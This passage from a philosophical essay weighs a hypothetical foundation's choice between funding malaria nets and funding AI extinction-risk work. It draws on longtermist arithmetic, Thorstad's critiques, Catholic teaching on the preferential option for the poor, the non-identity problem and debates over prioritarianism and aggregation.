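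All these figures apply only to the next grant. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, only one major foundation focused on AI risk, and it spent under $30 million a year. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold in a world that devoted 10 percent of its income to protecting the future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise think that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view. This partly answers Hupfer's fear that money would drain away from the poor without limit. The grant in the example buys less than it would have in 2021, because AI safety now has far more money and staff.

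The essay now appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and Thorstad, one of her sharpest critics. In another chapter, two economists still start from the 2021 estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, but use it to argue for something quite different.

### Beckstead on lives in rich and poor countries

Greaves and MacAskill leave out any long-run effects of the nets. Nick Beckstead had discussed such effects in his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, in a passage that critics have quoted ever since. He distinguished the direct benefit of an action from its ripple effects, which spread through a society for generations. He thought saving a life in a rich country might have larger ripple effects than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He wrote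 that although the two are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards, it now seemed more plausible to him that saving the life in the rich country is substantially more important, "other things being equal".

Beckstead's statement is sharply opposed to the option for the poor. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, attacked the passage in *Current Affairs* in 2021, objecting that many countries are poor because of colonialism, exploitation and Western meddling. A liberation theologian would say much the same. If the rich world's wealth came partly from injustice, Beckstead's reasoning makes the proceeds of that injustice a reason to save the rich first.

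Beckstead's defenders answer that he was comparing the effects of saving people, not what the people are worth. They also point out that other things are far from equal, since saving a life in a rich country usually costs many times more than $5,000. A donor who accepted the whole passage could therefore still have good reason to fund bed nets rather than a hospital in Boston. Beckstead himself concluded that donors should try to shape the far future, not that they should subsidize hospitals for the rich.

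The defenders are right about what the passage means, and probably about what follows from it in practice. But part of the objection still holds. If the costs ever were equal, following the argument would mean passing over a poor woman because she is likely to produce less, whereas in Catholic teaching her claim rests on her need. The poverty that puts her in danger would also lower the estimated value of rescuing her.

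The factual premise is doubtful too. Ripple effects include children and grandchildren as well as inventions, and the economists Alexandrie and Eden examine these effects in their chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025). In standard economic models, the number of children people have depends on their wages and wealth, not on the size of the world's population. If an intervention saves lives and adds capital in the same proportion, wages and wealth per person stay the same, the survivors have families of the usual size, and every later generation is larger by the same fraction. Alexandrie and Eden consider a package that combines $5,000 for nets with $40,000 of capital for the people whose lives the nets save. On the 10<sup>24</sup> estimate, $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion expected lives.

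In the running example, $10 million would pay for about 222 of these packages. That would enlarge every later generation by one part in 36 million, or 2.8 billion extra people on Riedener's total of 10<sup>17</sup>, about 280 times what the AI grant achieves. On Greaves and MacAskill's more optimistic figures for AI-risk work, the AI grant would again achieve more, but less than four times as much.

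Alexandrie and Eden do not recommend the package, which they call unconventional and perhaps politically impractical. The calculation also assumes that one model of fertility holds forever. If land or energy eventually limits the population, the extra people do not permanently change its size. Greaves and MacAskill would find it a suspicious coincidence if the best way to help people now were also the best way to help the far future. Still, a trustee who accepts the enormous numbers cannot assume that they favor AI over the poor, because that depends on which long chain of guesses one trusts more.

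### Should a one-in-ten-billion chance decide?

Many people who usually choose by expected value hesitate at odds like these. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for certain with taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always requires such gambles when the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their own argument could fail.

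They answer it with an argument by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Most people would call it an improvement to make a sure benefit very slightly less certain but far larger. If this exchange is repeated often enough, the result is a minute chance of an immense benefit. Someone who prefers the sure benefit to that final gamble must either refuse at least one exchange, however small the loss of probability and however great the gain, or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. Beckstead and Thomas show that refusing leads to strange results of its own, including extreme aversion to risk. Avoiding fanaticism therefore has drawbacks, but a trustee may think them worth accepting.

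Greaves and MacAskill add that the odds need not be so extreme. Cyclists wear helmets against a one-in-a-million chance of death, and they estimate that $1 billion of AI-risk work would have a greater chance than that of succeeding. For a single donor who gives $10,000, they consider odds of one in ten billion, the same as in the running example, and concede that people hardly ever base everyday decisions on a probability that small. They are inclined to distrust intuitions about tiny probabilities. The trustees might also see their grant as part of a joint effort whose combined chance of success is not tiny, as many voters see their vote.

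Greaves and MacAskill also make a claim about duty, which they defend without assuming that only results matter. They hold that a person ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small, and no serious moral prohibition applies. The trustees sacrifice nothing personally by choosing one grant over another, so by this principle they ought to fund the AI group.

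One could object that small benefits to very many individuals do not add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One soldier makes almost no difference to the prospects of any other particular person, yet he may well have a duty to enlist. They acknowledge in a footnote that the soldier does not give up a chance to save many identified people, which may make his case different from a choice between near and far benefits. The trustees do give up something close to that chance, because the villagers already exist, even though nobody can say in advance which 2,000 of them the nets would save.

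### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

Unlike most critics, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that total welfare is what matters and that we should choose by expected value. But he argues that longtermists miscalculate that value, and that correcting their errors often makes preventing extinction worth far less than they suppose.

One mistake is to treat the whole future as something that can be secured all at once. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk of extinction has to stay below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. Reducing the total risk by a millionth of one percentage point, as Bostrom discusses, may therefore require people to make each century about 100,000 times safer than this one, even though the change sounds tiny. Thorstad also doubts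 that anyone now alive can do much about dangers a million years away.

The AI grant in the example is open to the same objection. At most it gets humanity through this century, after which people have to survive all the others. Thorstad calls the remaining danger background risk, and it enters the sum much as a discount rate does. If the risk is the same in every century, the number of lives gained equals the number of lives in a century, multiplied by the reduction in this century's risk and divided by the risk per century:

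lives gained = (lives per century × reduction in this century's risk) ÷ risk per century

Ten billion lives in a century multiplied by a risk reduction of one in ten billion equals one, so the AI grant's value in lives is one divided by the risk in each century. The grant is worth five lives if that risk is 20 percent and 100 if it is 1 percent. The nets save 2,000 lives, and the grant matches them only if the risk in each century is as low as 1 in 2,000.

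A larger background risk makes the formula's result smaller, which surprised many people in the field. Someone who thinks humanity faces great danger in every century should therefore value the AI grant less. *High risk, low reward*, another of Thorstad's papers, is about this point. So the alarming odds given by people who work on AI do not by themselves support the argument from a vast future, though they may well support a different argument, about people who are already alive.

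Thorstad tests his corrections on a published estimate for biosecurity, based on governments spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 percent. One of its models gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved, well below the $100 or so for the best global health charities. If the overall risk is 20 percent a century and the spending helps only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

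His remaining objection is that longtermists often ask how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, rather than how many children people are likely to have, as demographers do. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. In many countries they have well below the two or so needed to keep a population stable. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and no more than 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born. With 30 billion future people, the AI grant in the example is worth three lives.

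A projection of today's birth rates over thousands of years could easily be wrong. Groups that have large families might eventually make up most of the population, or technology might make raising children much easier. Thorstad doubts both, because birth rates are falling even among the groups with the largest families, and washing machines did not bring large families back. But his case does not depend on the projection. He also examines a model in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, preventing extinction beats global health as long as the risk stays below about 1.3 percent a century. If settlers pause for a thousand years to build up each new planet, the threshold falls to about 0.15 percent.

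### Will the danger pass?

The most important reply is that the risk may not stay the same. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes lasting dangers, such as nuclear war, from dangers of transition, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, which humanity may have to get through only once. If people survive that transition, the danger may largely be over, and a friendly superintelligence might protect them from other threats. The essay gives this or some other route to lasting safety a probability of 5 or 10 percent. When a commenter asked why the figure was not 0.5 or 50 percent, the reply was that it was a subjective judgment.

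Even the commenter's lower figure would be enough for the trustees to favor the AI grant. If lasting safety begins after this century, the grant is worth the full ten million lives, so a 0.5 percent chance of it is worth 50,000, or 25 times as many as the nets save. The nets would be the better choice only if the trustees put the chance below about 1 in 5,000. Chappell (2025) argues more generally in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that, because nobody knows which picture of the future is right, even a small chance of enormous stakes deserves attention, and one model in which the stakes are small can't rule out that chance. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, finds an earlier version of Chappell's answer to Thorstad persuasive.

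Thorstad argues that the evidence is weak for what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. For the hypothesis to hold, risk would have to fall almost to zero and stay there almost permanently. Surviving the AI transition would not be enough if engineered diseases, or some technology nobody has thought of yet, then kept the risk at 1 percent per century.

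Uncertainty about the risk does not always save the longtermist's argument either. *Extinction risk and longtermism* mentions two estimates of a constant risk, 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent a year. Someone who finds them equally credible should value the AI grant at about 55 lives, the average of roughly 10 and 100, which is still far fewer than 2,000. The longtermist needs some probability of a future that is almost free of risk. I would be overconfident to give such a future no probability, but to include it, the trustees would have to multiply a guess about their grant by a guess about the next billion years.

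The table changes the inputs to the illustrative $10 million grant, one or two at a time.

| Assumption | Expected lives from the AI grant | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 10<sup>17</sup> future people, risk cut by one in ten billion | 10 million | 5,000 times as many |
| Nets save a life for $4,000 instead of $5,000 | 10 million | 4,000 times as many |
| Risk cut by one in ten million, the rate Greaves and MacAskill use | 10 billion | 5 million times as many |
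| 10<sup>24</sup> future people | 100 trillion | 50 billion times as many |
| 10<sup>14</sup> future people | 10,000 | 5 times as many |
| 30 billion future people | 3 | about 1/700 as many |
| Risk stays at 1 percent a century | 100 | 1/20 as many |
| 1 percent chance of lasting safety after this century, otherwise as in the row above | about 100,000 | 50 times as many |

The price of a net hardly affects the result, although researchers have studied it more carefully than the other inputs. The size of the future, the chance of lasting safety and the grant's effect on the risk can each change the result by a factor of thousands or more. Of these three, the trustees could learn most about the grant's effect by questioning the AI group about its plans. If the grant cut the risk by one in 100 trillion rather than one in ten billion, it would be worth 1,000 expected lives, half as many as the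 nets save.

People who work in the field do not seem to take the largest ratios at face value. In a 2018 survey that Riedener cites, leaders of the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good, judged work on the far future to be 33 times as effective as work on poverty. Giving substantial extra weight to the poor could change where the money goes if the ratio is 33 to one, but not if it is 50 billion to one.

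## Do future people count among the poor?

Giving extra weight to the poor favors the nets only if the people who gain from the AI grant are not poor themselves. If everyone who might live in the future counted as poor, the trustees would have to multiply the AI grant's ten million expected lives by the same factor as the 2,000 lives the nets save. The AI grant would still be worth 5,000 times as much, so the option for the poor would make no difference to the choice.

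*Sleeping Neighbors*, by the theological ethicists Heron and Ranganathan, argues for treating people of the remote future as neighbors. The title adapts a term from the philosopher Brian Barry, who called such people "sleepers". Barry pointed out that we can affect how well future generations live, and even whether they live, while they can do nothing to us. Heron and Ranganathan start from the commandment to love one's neighbor, which does not list characteristics a neighbor must have. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a neighbor seems to be anyone we can help, including an enemy. They see no reason why distance in time should disqualify a person if distance in space does not. They add that God's covenant with Israel extends forward to all later descendants as well as back to Abraham.

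Heron and Ranganathan also argue from vulnerability. When the sea rises, wealthy people can afford to leave and their poorer neighbors often can't. The gap in vulnerability is much wider between rich and poor countries, and they think it is widest between the living and the "utterly vulnerable societies of those who do not yet exist".

Longtermists such as MacAskill add that future people cannot vote, lobby or protest, so politicians have little reason to think about them. That fits part of Leo's definition of poverty in *Dilexi te*, which includes people who cannot make themselves heard. In *Magnifica humanitas* (65, 67 and 76), Leo also says that the use of goods and technology must be accountable to future generations, among others. CAFOD, a Catholic aid agency, takes him to mean in its guide *Magnifica humanitas explained* that every person, now and in the future, has a right to what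 God has given to sustain life, and that this now extends to technologies such as AI.

But a right that everyone has is not a preference for the poor. Leo describes future people as heirs to the earth, and heirs can be rich. Benedict XVI (2009), in *If You Want to Cultivate Peace, Protect Creation*, wrote of a responsibility for all humanity, "especially the poor and future generations", which gives priority to both groups but treats them as distinct. People who have no voice are easy to neglect, but they are not necessarily needy. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, the average person a century from now will have about seven times as much as the average person today, despite having had no vote in 2026. Anyone who counts all future people as poor because they are voiceless faces the same problem as CAPP-USA does with its dissolute millionaire.

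It is much easier to defend a narrower claim, that some people living a century from now will lack food, clean water or medicine, partly because of what people do today. They will be poor in the ordinary sense, and their being born later does not excuse anyone who caused their poverty. Heron and Ranganathan need only this claim for their argument about climate, since people in a damaged world would lack the goods the two want to protect, such as security and fair access to material things. Of the five demands that the option makes, the only one that cannot be met for these people is a share in decisions, and someone alive now could at least speak for them.

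### Does Francis put today's poor first?

The most quoted papal passage on the subject is in *Laudato si'*, the encyclical on the environment by Francis (2015). In paragraph 158 he derives the preferential option from the common good, because so many people now lack basic rights. In 159 he extends the common good to future generations and calls solidarity with them "a basic question of justice". His reason is that the world we received "also belongs to those who will follow us", and it does not depend on how many of them there will be. He also quotes the Portuguese bishops, who described the environment as a loan that each generation must hand on to the next. In 160 he adds that our own dignity is at stake in what we leave behind, and in 161 that we should consider how we will answer to those who have to live with it.

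In paragraph 162 he blames the neglect of both groups on people's inability to look past their present interests, which keeps them from thinking seriously about future generations and from noticing those whom development has left out. In the English version he then asks readers to think of the poor of the future and "also today's poor", who have only a short time on earth and "cannot keep on waiting". A trustee could quote this passage in support of either grant.

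Other versions are less even-handed. In the Spanish, Francis asks readers not to imagine only the poor of the future, because it is enough to remember the poor of today. In the Italian, he asks them not to lose themselves in imagining the future poor. The Latin, which the Vatican (2015) printed in its official gazette that September, is the bluntest. In it, Francis says that we should leave aside thought of the future poor and that it is enough to remember those of our own time. Someone who read only that sentence would conclude that today's poor come before the future poor.

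The next sentence makes this hard to believe. In all four languages Francis goes on with "hence" or its equivalent and quotes Benedict, who had called for solidarity within the present generation "in addition to" a fairer solidarity between generations. Benedict was thinking mainly of relations between developing and industrialized countries, and he had opened the same paragraph by calling for more solidarity between generations, which he also treated as urgent. Francis's "hence" would make no sense if he had just told readers to forget one of the two groups. More probably, he meant that readers need not picture victims in the next century to see that something is wrong, because there are victims in front of them. Panchèvre, in *Intergenerational and intragenerational solidarity*, a short commentary for the *National Catholic Reporter*, likewise takes him to mean that concern for the future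 must not crowd out the needs of the poor today, though she works from the milder English.

Francis (2020) made a similar point in September 2020, speaking to groups that the encyclical had inspired. He called for work today for the sake of everyone's future and warned that the young and the poor will hold us to account. Citing the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, he said the real challenge is not how we ourselves will manage but what life will be like for the next generation.

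Francis gives today's poor one advantage, because they are running out of time, but he doesn't rank the two groups by how much they matter. Suppose the foundation could invest its $10 million at 5 percent for fifty years and buy nets then. If nets still cost the same and malaria were still common, it would save about 23,000 people instead of 2,000. Everyone in this comparison is or will be poor, and nobody's existence is in doubt. A trustee who only counted lives would wait. Francis's remark about people who cannot keep on waiting is a reason not to, and even the mild English version seems enough to rule out a policy of always investing and never buying nets, though it doesn't settle how much the trustees may set aside.

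The same reason could also favor the AI group. If Christiano is even roughly right about the next three years, work to prevent an AI takeover can't wait either, and money that arrives in 2040 may come too late to help anyone.

The Mexican philosopher Rodrigo Guerra López, secretary of the Vatican's commission for Latin America, suggests a different relation between the two duties. In *Who is responsible for the future?*, Guerra López (2025) complains that people live imprisoned in the short term and holds that they can take charge of the future only by relearning the parable of the Good Samaritan "in a concrete and personal way". He credits the idea to Anna Rowlands, whose book on Catholic social teaching draws on Hannah Arendt, Simone Weil and Ivan Illich. On this account, Christ enters the present through the weakest person at hand, and by taking in someone who is wounded we see that the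 present already contains a future in which evil does not have the last word.

This is a claim about how people become responsible, and Guerra López offers no evidence for it beyond the theology. The history of longtermism happens to give it some support. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade people to give a tenth of their income to fight global poverty, and turned to the far future afterwards. A cynic would say that they learned responsibility by helping the poor and then abandoned them. Whether or not that is true, Guerra López gives the trustees a good reason to distrust a foundation that plans for the far future and has never dealt with a poor person, but he doesn't explain how a foundation that has done so should divide its money.

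### Future people and possible people

Francis, Benedict, and Heron and Ranganathan all assume that there will be future generations. Benedict writes of those who "will come after us". Heron and Ranganathan write of people who do not *yet* exist, and their image of a sleeping neighbor implies someone who will wake up. They take the image from a Gospel story, but the girl whom Jesus describes as asleep already has a body and a father who is frantic about her.

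The longtermist argument from numbers concerns a different group, people who may never exist. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that longtermists increasingly rest their case on risks that could prevent future generations "from ever being born". If an AI catastrophe killed everyone in 2040, a girl born in Malawi in 2035 would be among the dead. She has not been conceived yet, but she would live for five years and lose the rest of her life. She is a future person, and the trustees can wrong her as surely as they can wrong her mother. But the grandchildren she would have had would never exist, so they would never go hungry or be shut out of a clinic, and the catastrophe would not deprive them of anything.

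The person-affecting view turns this difference into a general rule, that nothing is worse unless it is worse for someone. A famine is bad for a child because her life goes worse than it would have with enough to eat. If someone never exists, there is nobody whose life could have gone better. Philosophers still repeat Jan Narveson's 1973 phrase that we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. Riedener draws the same contrast. In *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective* (2022), the published version of his paper, he bases his case against extinction mainly on other grounds, such as humanity's failure to fulfil the nature God gave it.

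The rule has a well-known difficulty. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive this month would live for two years in constant pain. Nearly everyone thinks they should wait, although no child benefits from their waiting. Defenders of the rule answer that if the couple went ahead, there would be a child with a complaint against them. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why a possible child's misery counts against creating her while a possible child's happiness does not count in favor. Philosophers call this difference the Asymmetry and have not agreed on how to explain it.

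The trustees don't have to find one. They can accept that a world with more happy people in it is better, and that extinction would therefore be a terrible loss, while denying that people who never live are poor. The option for the poor is a response to need, and a child who is never conceived has no needs, unlike a child in pain. The asymmetry is therefore what one would expect within the option, whatever the truth about value in general.

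### The non-identity problem

A more serious objection is that the person-affecting view might exclude the future poor along with possible people. For example, a country might drain an aquifer instead of conserving it. This would bring a few decades of good harvests, then drought. It would also change where people move, whom they meet and when they have children. A girl born in a dry village in 2130 would never have existed if the country had conserved the water, because her great-grandparents would not have met. Her life is hard but worth living. The country has not made her or any of her neighbors worse off than they would have been, so it seems to have harmed no one.

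This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. *Eigenism* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a society takes a reckless path, and says that standard theories "struggle to explain exactly who is being wronged". *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) gives a version in which a policy causes radioactive pollution that sickens a later population, but different people would have lived without the policy.

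The problem also shows that it is too simple to describe future people as those who will exist whatever we choose. According to *Infinite utility* (2021), any two possible futures plausibly have no individuals in common. Hardly anyone born two centuries from now would have existed whatever we chose. Barring a catastrophe, there will be people in the future, but our choices affect who they are. If only particular people who are bound to exist could have claims on us, Heron and Ranganathan's sleepers would have almost no claims, and the girl in the dry village could not complain about the aquifer.

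Few people can believe that, and philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid it. Parfit's own response was the No-Difference View, that we should judge such choices as if they did not affect who will exist. If the same villagers had lived either way, draining the aquifer would plainly have been bad for them, so we should think it just as bad when the villagers are different. According to *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman thinks it impermissible to bring the sick population into existence because the other one could have been brought into existence instead. *Eigenism* has a stranger solution. It treats future people as later stages of a pattern that already exists today, so the depleted world does damage something real.

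Parfit's answer supports counting the future poor, but it doesn't support the argument from extinction. If we ignore the effect on identity, draining the aquifer is an ordinary case of leaving villagers without water. Ignoring it makes no difference in the case of extinction, because the choice is still between people and no people. Harman's reply also depends on there being another group that could have lived in better conditions. The *Eigenism* pattern would end if humanity did, so it does give a reason to prevent extinction, but the loss would fall on humanity as a whole, and the poor would have no special place in it.

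Francis's image of a loan suggests a further answer, though he was not writing about this puzzle. Suppose a tenant ruins the plumbing in a flat, so the landlord has to cut the rent, and the next tenant moves in only because the flat is cheap. She would never have lived there if the pipes had worked, yet she has a fair complaint when there is no water. The comparison is imperfect, since she would have lived somewhere else, whereas the girl in the village would not have lived at all. The tenant's claim belongs to whoever comes next, and nobody has to know her name to respect it. If the first tenant burns the building down instead, there is no next tenant to complain, but the owner still can. In Francis's image the owner is God, so a Catholic argument against extinction would have to start roughly from God's claim as owner.

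Applied carelessly, the distinction between future and possible people can make extinction look like a cure for poverty. Some of the people who will live if humanity survives will be poor. Extinction seems better if their hunger counts as a reason against humanity's survival, while the fact that possible people would never exist doesn't count as a reason for it. But the option for the poor calls for leaving the future poor better off, not for reducing their number by any means available. The US bishops gave its purpose as helping the poor to become active members of society, which requires that they be alive. Elsewhere in *Laudato si’*, Francis criticizes people whose only answer to poverty is a lower birth rate.

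### Is never existing the greatest deprivation?

A longtermist might object that nonexistence is the deepest poverty. A boy who dies of malaria at three has at least had three years of life, while someone who never exists because of extinction has nothing. On this view, the people whom extinction prevents would have the first claim on the foundation.

If so, extinction is a small part of the problem. Every couple who stop at two children leave a third in this extreme poverty. However many people live, an unlimited number who could have lived will not, so no amount of giving could reduce the number of the deprived. The trustees would have to consider dropping both grants and paying people to have large families, provided the children's lives were good enough. This is very hard to square with Catholic practice. The Church honors celibacy in its priests, monks and nuns. In his 1968 encyclical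 on birth control, *Humanae vitae*, Paul VI accepted that a married couple may have serious reasons to avoid another child, even for an indefinite time. He could hardly have done so if he had thought that each such decision condemned somebody to the worst of all deprivations.

The Church's defense of unborn life covers human beings from conception onwards, so it doesn't clearly support counting people not yet conceived among the poor. In *Evangelii gaudium*, Francis put unborn children among the vulnerable for whom the Church wants to care with particular love, in the chapter that contains his long treatment of the poor. If a being with no voice and no memories can have that status, perhaps a possible person can too. But an embryo already exists and can be injured or killed, while before conception there is no one to injure. The Church also rejects the idea that souls exist before conception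 and wait for bodies, a view associated with the theologian Origen that it condemned in the sixth century. If it had accepted that idea, extinction would leave real souls without bodies, and the longtermist would have a much stronger case.

Catholic opposition to contraception is a closer parallel because it does concern people who have not been conceived. For centuries canon law contained a text, included in Gregory IX's collection of 1234, that required anyone who gave a man or woman a potion to prevent conception to be treated as a murderer. Read literally, this comes close to treating the child who is never conceived as a victim. In *Humanae vitae*, Paul VI instead objected to contraception because it separates two meanings of the sexual act, the union of the couple and the transmission of life. He did not mention any wrong to the child. A Catholic can therefore accept everything in the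 encyclical and still hold that possible people have no claims.

Catholics regard new life as a gift, and Benedict XVI quoted Paul VI's teaching that we may not ignore those who will come after us "to enlarge the human family". Paul VI was writing about duties to people who will exist, but his phrase also fits the view that it would be bad for the human family to end. But a person must exist to receive a gift, so no one is left in want if a new life never begins.

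Whether the option applies to the AI group's work depends largely on which danger the group addresses. If it tries to prevent the kind of permanent AI-backed tyranny that Greaves and MacAskill describe, it serves people who would live under that regime, many of them perhaps in misery, and the trustees can count them among the poor of the future. The $10 million grant in the running example only lowers the chance of extinction, by one in ten billion. If the catastrophe came in 2040, when about nine billion people will be alive, the grant would save 0.9 expected lives among people alive at the time, only some of whom would be poor. Nearly all the other ten million expected lives belong to possible people. The trustees may still think it good that such people should live, and may give that good as much weight as any other, but they can't add the extra weight that the option reserves for the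 poor.

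## Does a priority for the poor hold when the numbers are very large?

The trustees could agree that possible people are not poor and still fund the AI group. Ten million expected lives might count for more than 2,000 lives, even if the 2,000 have a special claim on the foundation. Whether the larger number prevails depends on how the trustees turn that claim into a rule. If they multiply benefits to the poor by some number, the poor come first only until the future population gets large enough. If they refuse to add up certain benefits, the poor can come first however large that population gets, but the refusal also rules out decisions that nearly everyone, including Catholics, thinks reasonable.

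### How much extra weight would the poor need?

Suppose the trustees count each poor life saved as *w* lives. If the nets save *L* poor people, the nets are worth *wL*. If the AI grant lowers the chance of extinction by *p*, and *N* people could live in the future, the grant is worth *pN*. The two come out equal when

w = pN ÷ L

This is the break-even weight. In the running example *p* is one in ten billion, *N* is 10<sup>17</sup> and *L* is 2,000, so it is 5,000. Trustees should buy nets if they give a poor person's life more weight than this, and fund the AI group if they give it less. The AI grant also protects poor people alive at the time, and their lives should get the same weight. But it saves fewer than one of them in expectation, so counting them raises the break-even weight only to about 5,002.

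Whatever fixed weight the trustees choose, a large enough future will outweigh it. With a weight of 1,000, the AI grant wins once *N* passes 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, and with a weight of a million, once *N* passes 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The break-even weight is 500 if *N* is 10<sup>16</sup>, which Greaves and Tarsney call a typical lower-end estimate, and 50 billion if *N* is 10<sup>24</sup>. Even if trustees are fairly sure that the future will be small and use a weight of a million, a one-in-50-quadrillion chance that humanity fills the Milky Way with 10<sup>36</sup> people is enough by itself to favor the AI group. They could raise the weight whenever someone raises the estimate of *N*, but they would then be following a rule that the poor always win.

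Prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, is the closest idea in philosophy to this rule. Parfit made it prominent in a 1991 lecture, using a case from Thomas Nagel. A father can move to a suburb, which would be better for his healthy child, or to a city where his sick child can get treatment. Parfit gave the children's well-being as 25 and 9 in the suburb and 20 and 10 in the city. The suburb has the higher total, but many people think the father may choose the city. The healthy child loses five units there and the sick child gains one, so the two options come out equal if a unit for the sick child counts five times as much as a unit for the healthy one.

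According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), prioritarians put each person's lifetime well-being through a function that rises more and more slowly, then add up the results, so an extra unit counts for less the better off its recipient already is. They don't usually pick a single multiplier, and how much less a unit counts depends on the function. If a unit counts in inverse proportion to the recipient's well-being, the suburb is still the better choice in Nagel's case, but if it counts in inverse proportion to the square of well-being, the city is slightly better. Under the second rule, a benefit to a villager would count 5,000 times as much as the same benefit to someone else only if the other person were about 70 times as well off.

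The legal scholar Matthew Adler, who has developed prioritarianism for use in public policy, defends a version of the view that keeps such weights finite. One of its conditions is continuity, which means a very small change in people's well-being can't reverse a clear ranking of two outcomes. Continuity rules out giving anyone absolute priority, so enough benefits to well-off people can always outweigh a benefit to a poor person, provided each is at least a certain size. Prioritarians also need a rule for comparing populations of different sizes. If that rule gives each additional happy life some fixed positive value, however small, a large enough *N* will outweigh the priority given to the poor.

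In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill reply more boldly that extra weight for the badly off, if anything, strengthens their case, because the work they recommend prevents catastrophes, which leave people very badly off. Their argument holds for grants that prevent a lasting tyranny, but not for the grant in the example, because people who never live are not badly off.

A weight of 5,000 is also hard to accept in other decisions. Suppose a flood threatens one destitute man on a riverbank and 4,000 comfortable people in a town, and the only rescue team can reach one place. At that weight, the team should go to the man. Hardly anyone would agree, and it would be hard to tell the 4,000 that the preference excludes nobody. The trustees could reserve the high weight for comparisons with possible people and use a lower one among the living. But then the result would depend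 mostly on a discount on possible people, which would favor a rich patient over the AI grant almost as strongly as it favors the villagers.

### Could basic needs come before everything else?

Strict priority avoids the problem of finding a number, because no quantity of other benefits can outweigh the basic needs of the poor. The nets meet a basic need, while most of the AI grant's value lies in other benefits. Under this rule, the trustees should therefore buy nets whether the future holds 10<sup>14</sup> people or 10<sup>45</sup>.

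Philosophers have proposed several such rules. Leximin ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares and considers the next worst-off only to break a tie. Sufficientists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, set a threshold of well-being and give people below it absolute priority over people above it. A threshold is probably closer than leximin to what a Catholic would want, since the Church teaches that everyone has a right to enough.

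Hundreds of millions of people lack food, clean water or medicine, and as long as any of them could use another dollar, strict priority forbids spending it on anything else. The foundation could not pay for a school orchestra, a history library or the AI group until poverty had ended. The rule becomes stranger still when outcomes are uncertain. If any improvement in the prospect of meeting a basic need comes first, the trustees would have to spend another $10 million to raise one villager's chance of getting enough to eat from 99.99 to 99.991 percent.

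No council or pope seems to have adopted a rule that lets nothing go to any purpose other than helping the poor, though the texts on urgent need may seem to support one. John Paul II came close in a 1984 address in Toronto, when he said that the needs of the poor take priority over the desires of the rich, but this puts needs above desires, not above every other good. In *Sollicitudo rei socialis* he wrote that it could be obligatory to sell costly church furnishings to feed and house people. He was discussing superfluous ornaments, and "could be" leaves room for judgment. In Mark's Gospel, some of the people at a dinner in Bethany complain that a woman has poured out perfume that could have been sold to help the poor, and Jesus defends her. Churches have used the story to excuse much extravagance, but it is hard to reconcile with such a rule, as is the Church's practice of maintaining universities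 and cathedrals.

A longtermist can also appeal to strict priority. The rule prevents other people's benefits from outweighing the needs of the poor, but it allows the needs of many poor people to outweigh those of a few. Suppose an AI grant lowered the chance of a permanent tyranny, rather than extinction, by one in ten billion. If 10<sup>17</sup> people would live under the regime and one in a thousand would starve because of it, the grant would spare 10,000 people from starvation in expectation, five times as many as the nets save. All 10,000 would be poor by any definition. So strict priority defeats the argument from possible people but not every argument from large numbers.

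### What if the trustees compare claims one at a time?

Some philosophers object to adding up benefits and harms across people. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a bystander who sees an unconscious man lying on a railway track. She can pull a lever that stops the train, but this will make all the passengers late. It seems she must pull it, however many passengers there are. If she added up their inconvenience, a large enough number of passengers would outweigh the man's life.

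The bystander can compare the man with each passenger in turn instead of adding up the passengers' delays. The man stands to lose his life, while no passenger stands to lose more than an hour or so. His claim is therefore stronger than any passenger's, and another million passengers would not change that. Curran gives two reasons for comparing people this way. First, nobody experiences the sum of all the delays, so a combined complaint would belong to no one. Second, weighing delays against the man's life at all might disrespect him by failing to take seriously what he stands to lose.

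On a fully non-aggregative view, we should always satisfy the strongest individual claim, even if that means saving one person from death rather than any number of people from paralysis. This is a serious drawback, so most philosophers in this tradition prefer limited aggregation, which adds up claims only if each is strong enough to be *relevant* to the strongest claim on the other side. For example, ten people facing paralysis can together outweigh one facing death, but no number of people facing a headache can.

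In Curran's main example, a philanthropist named Arthur can pay for treatment that will save the lives of ten patients. With the same money he can instead fund AI security research, which will halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. In expectation the research saves 50 people, 40 more than the treatment. But each patient stands to gain almost a whole life, while each citizen's risk of death falls by one in two million. Curran thinks anyone skeptical of aggregation must tell Arthur to fund the treatment.

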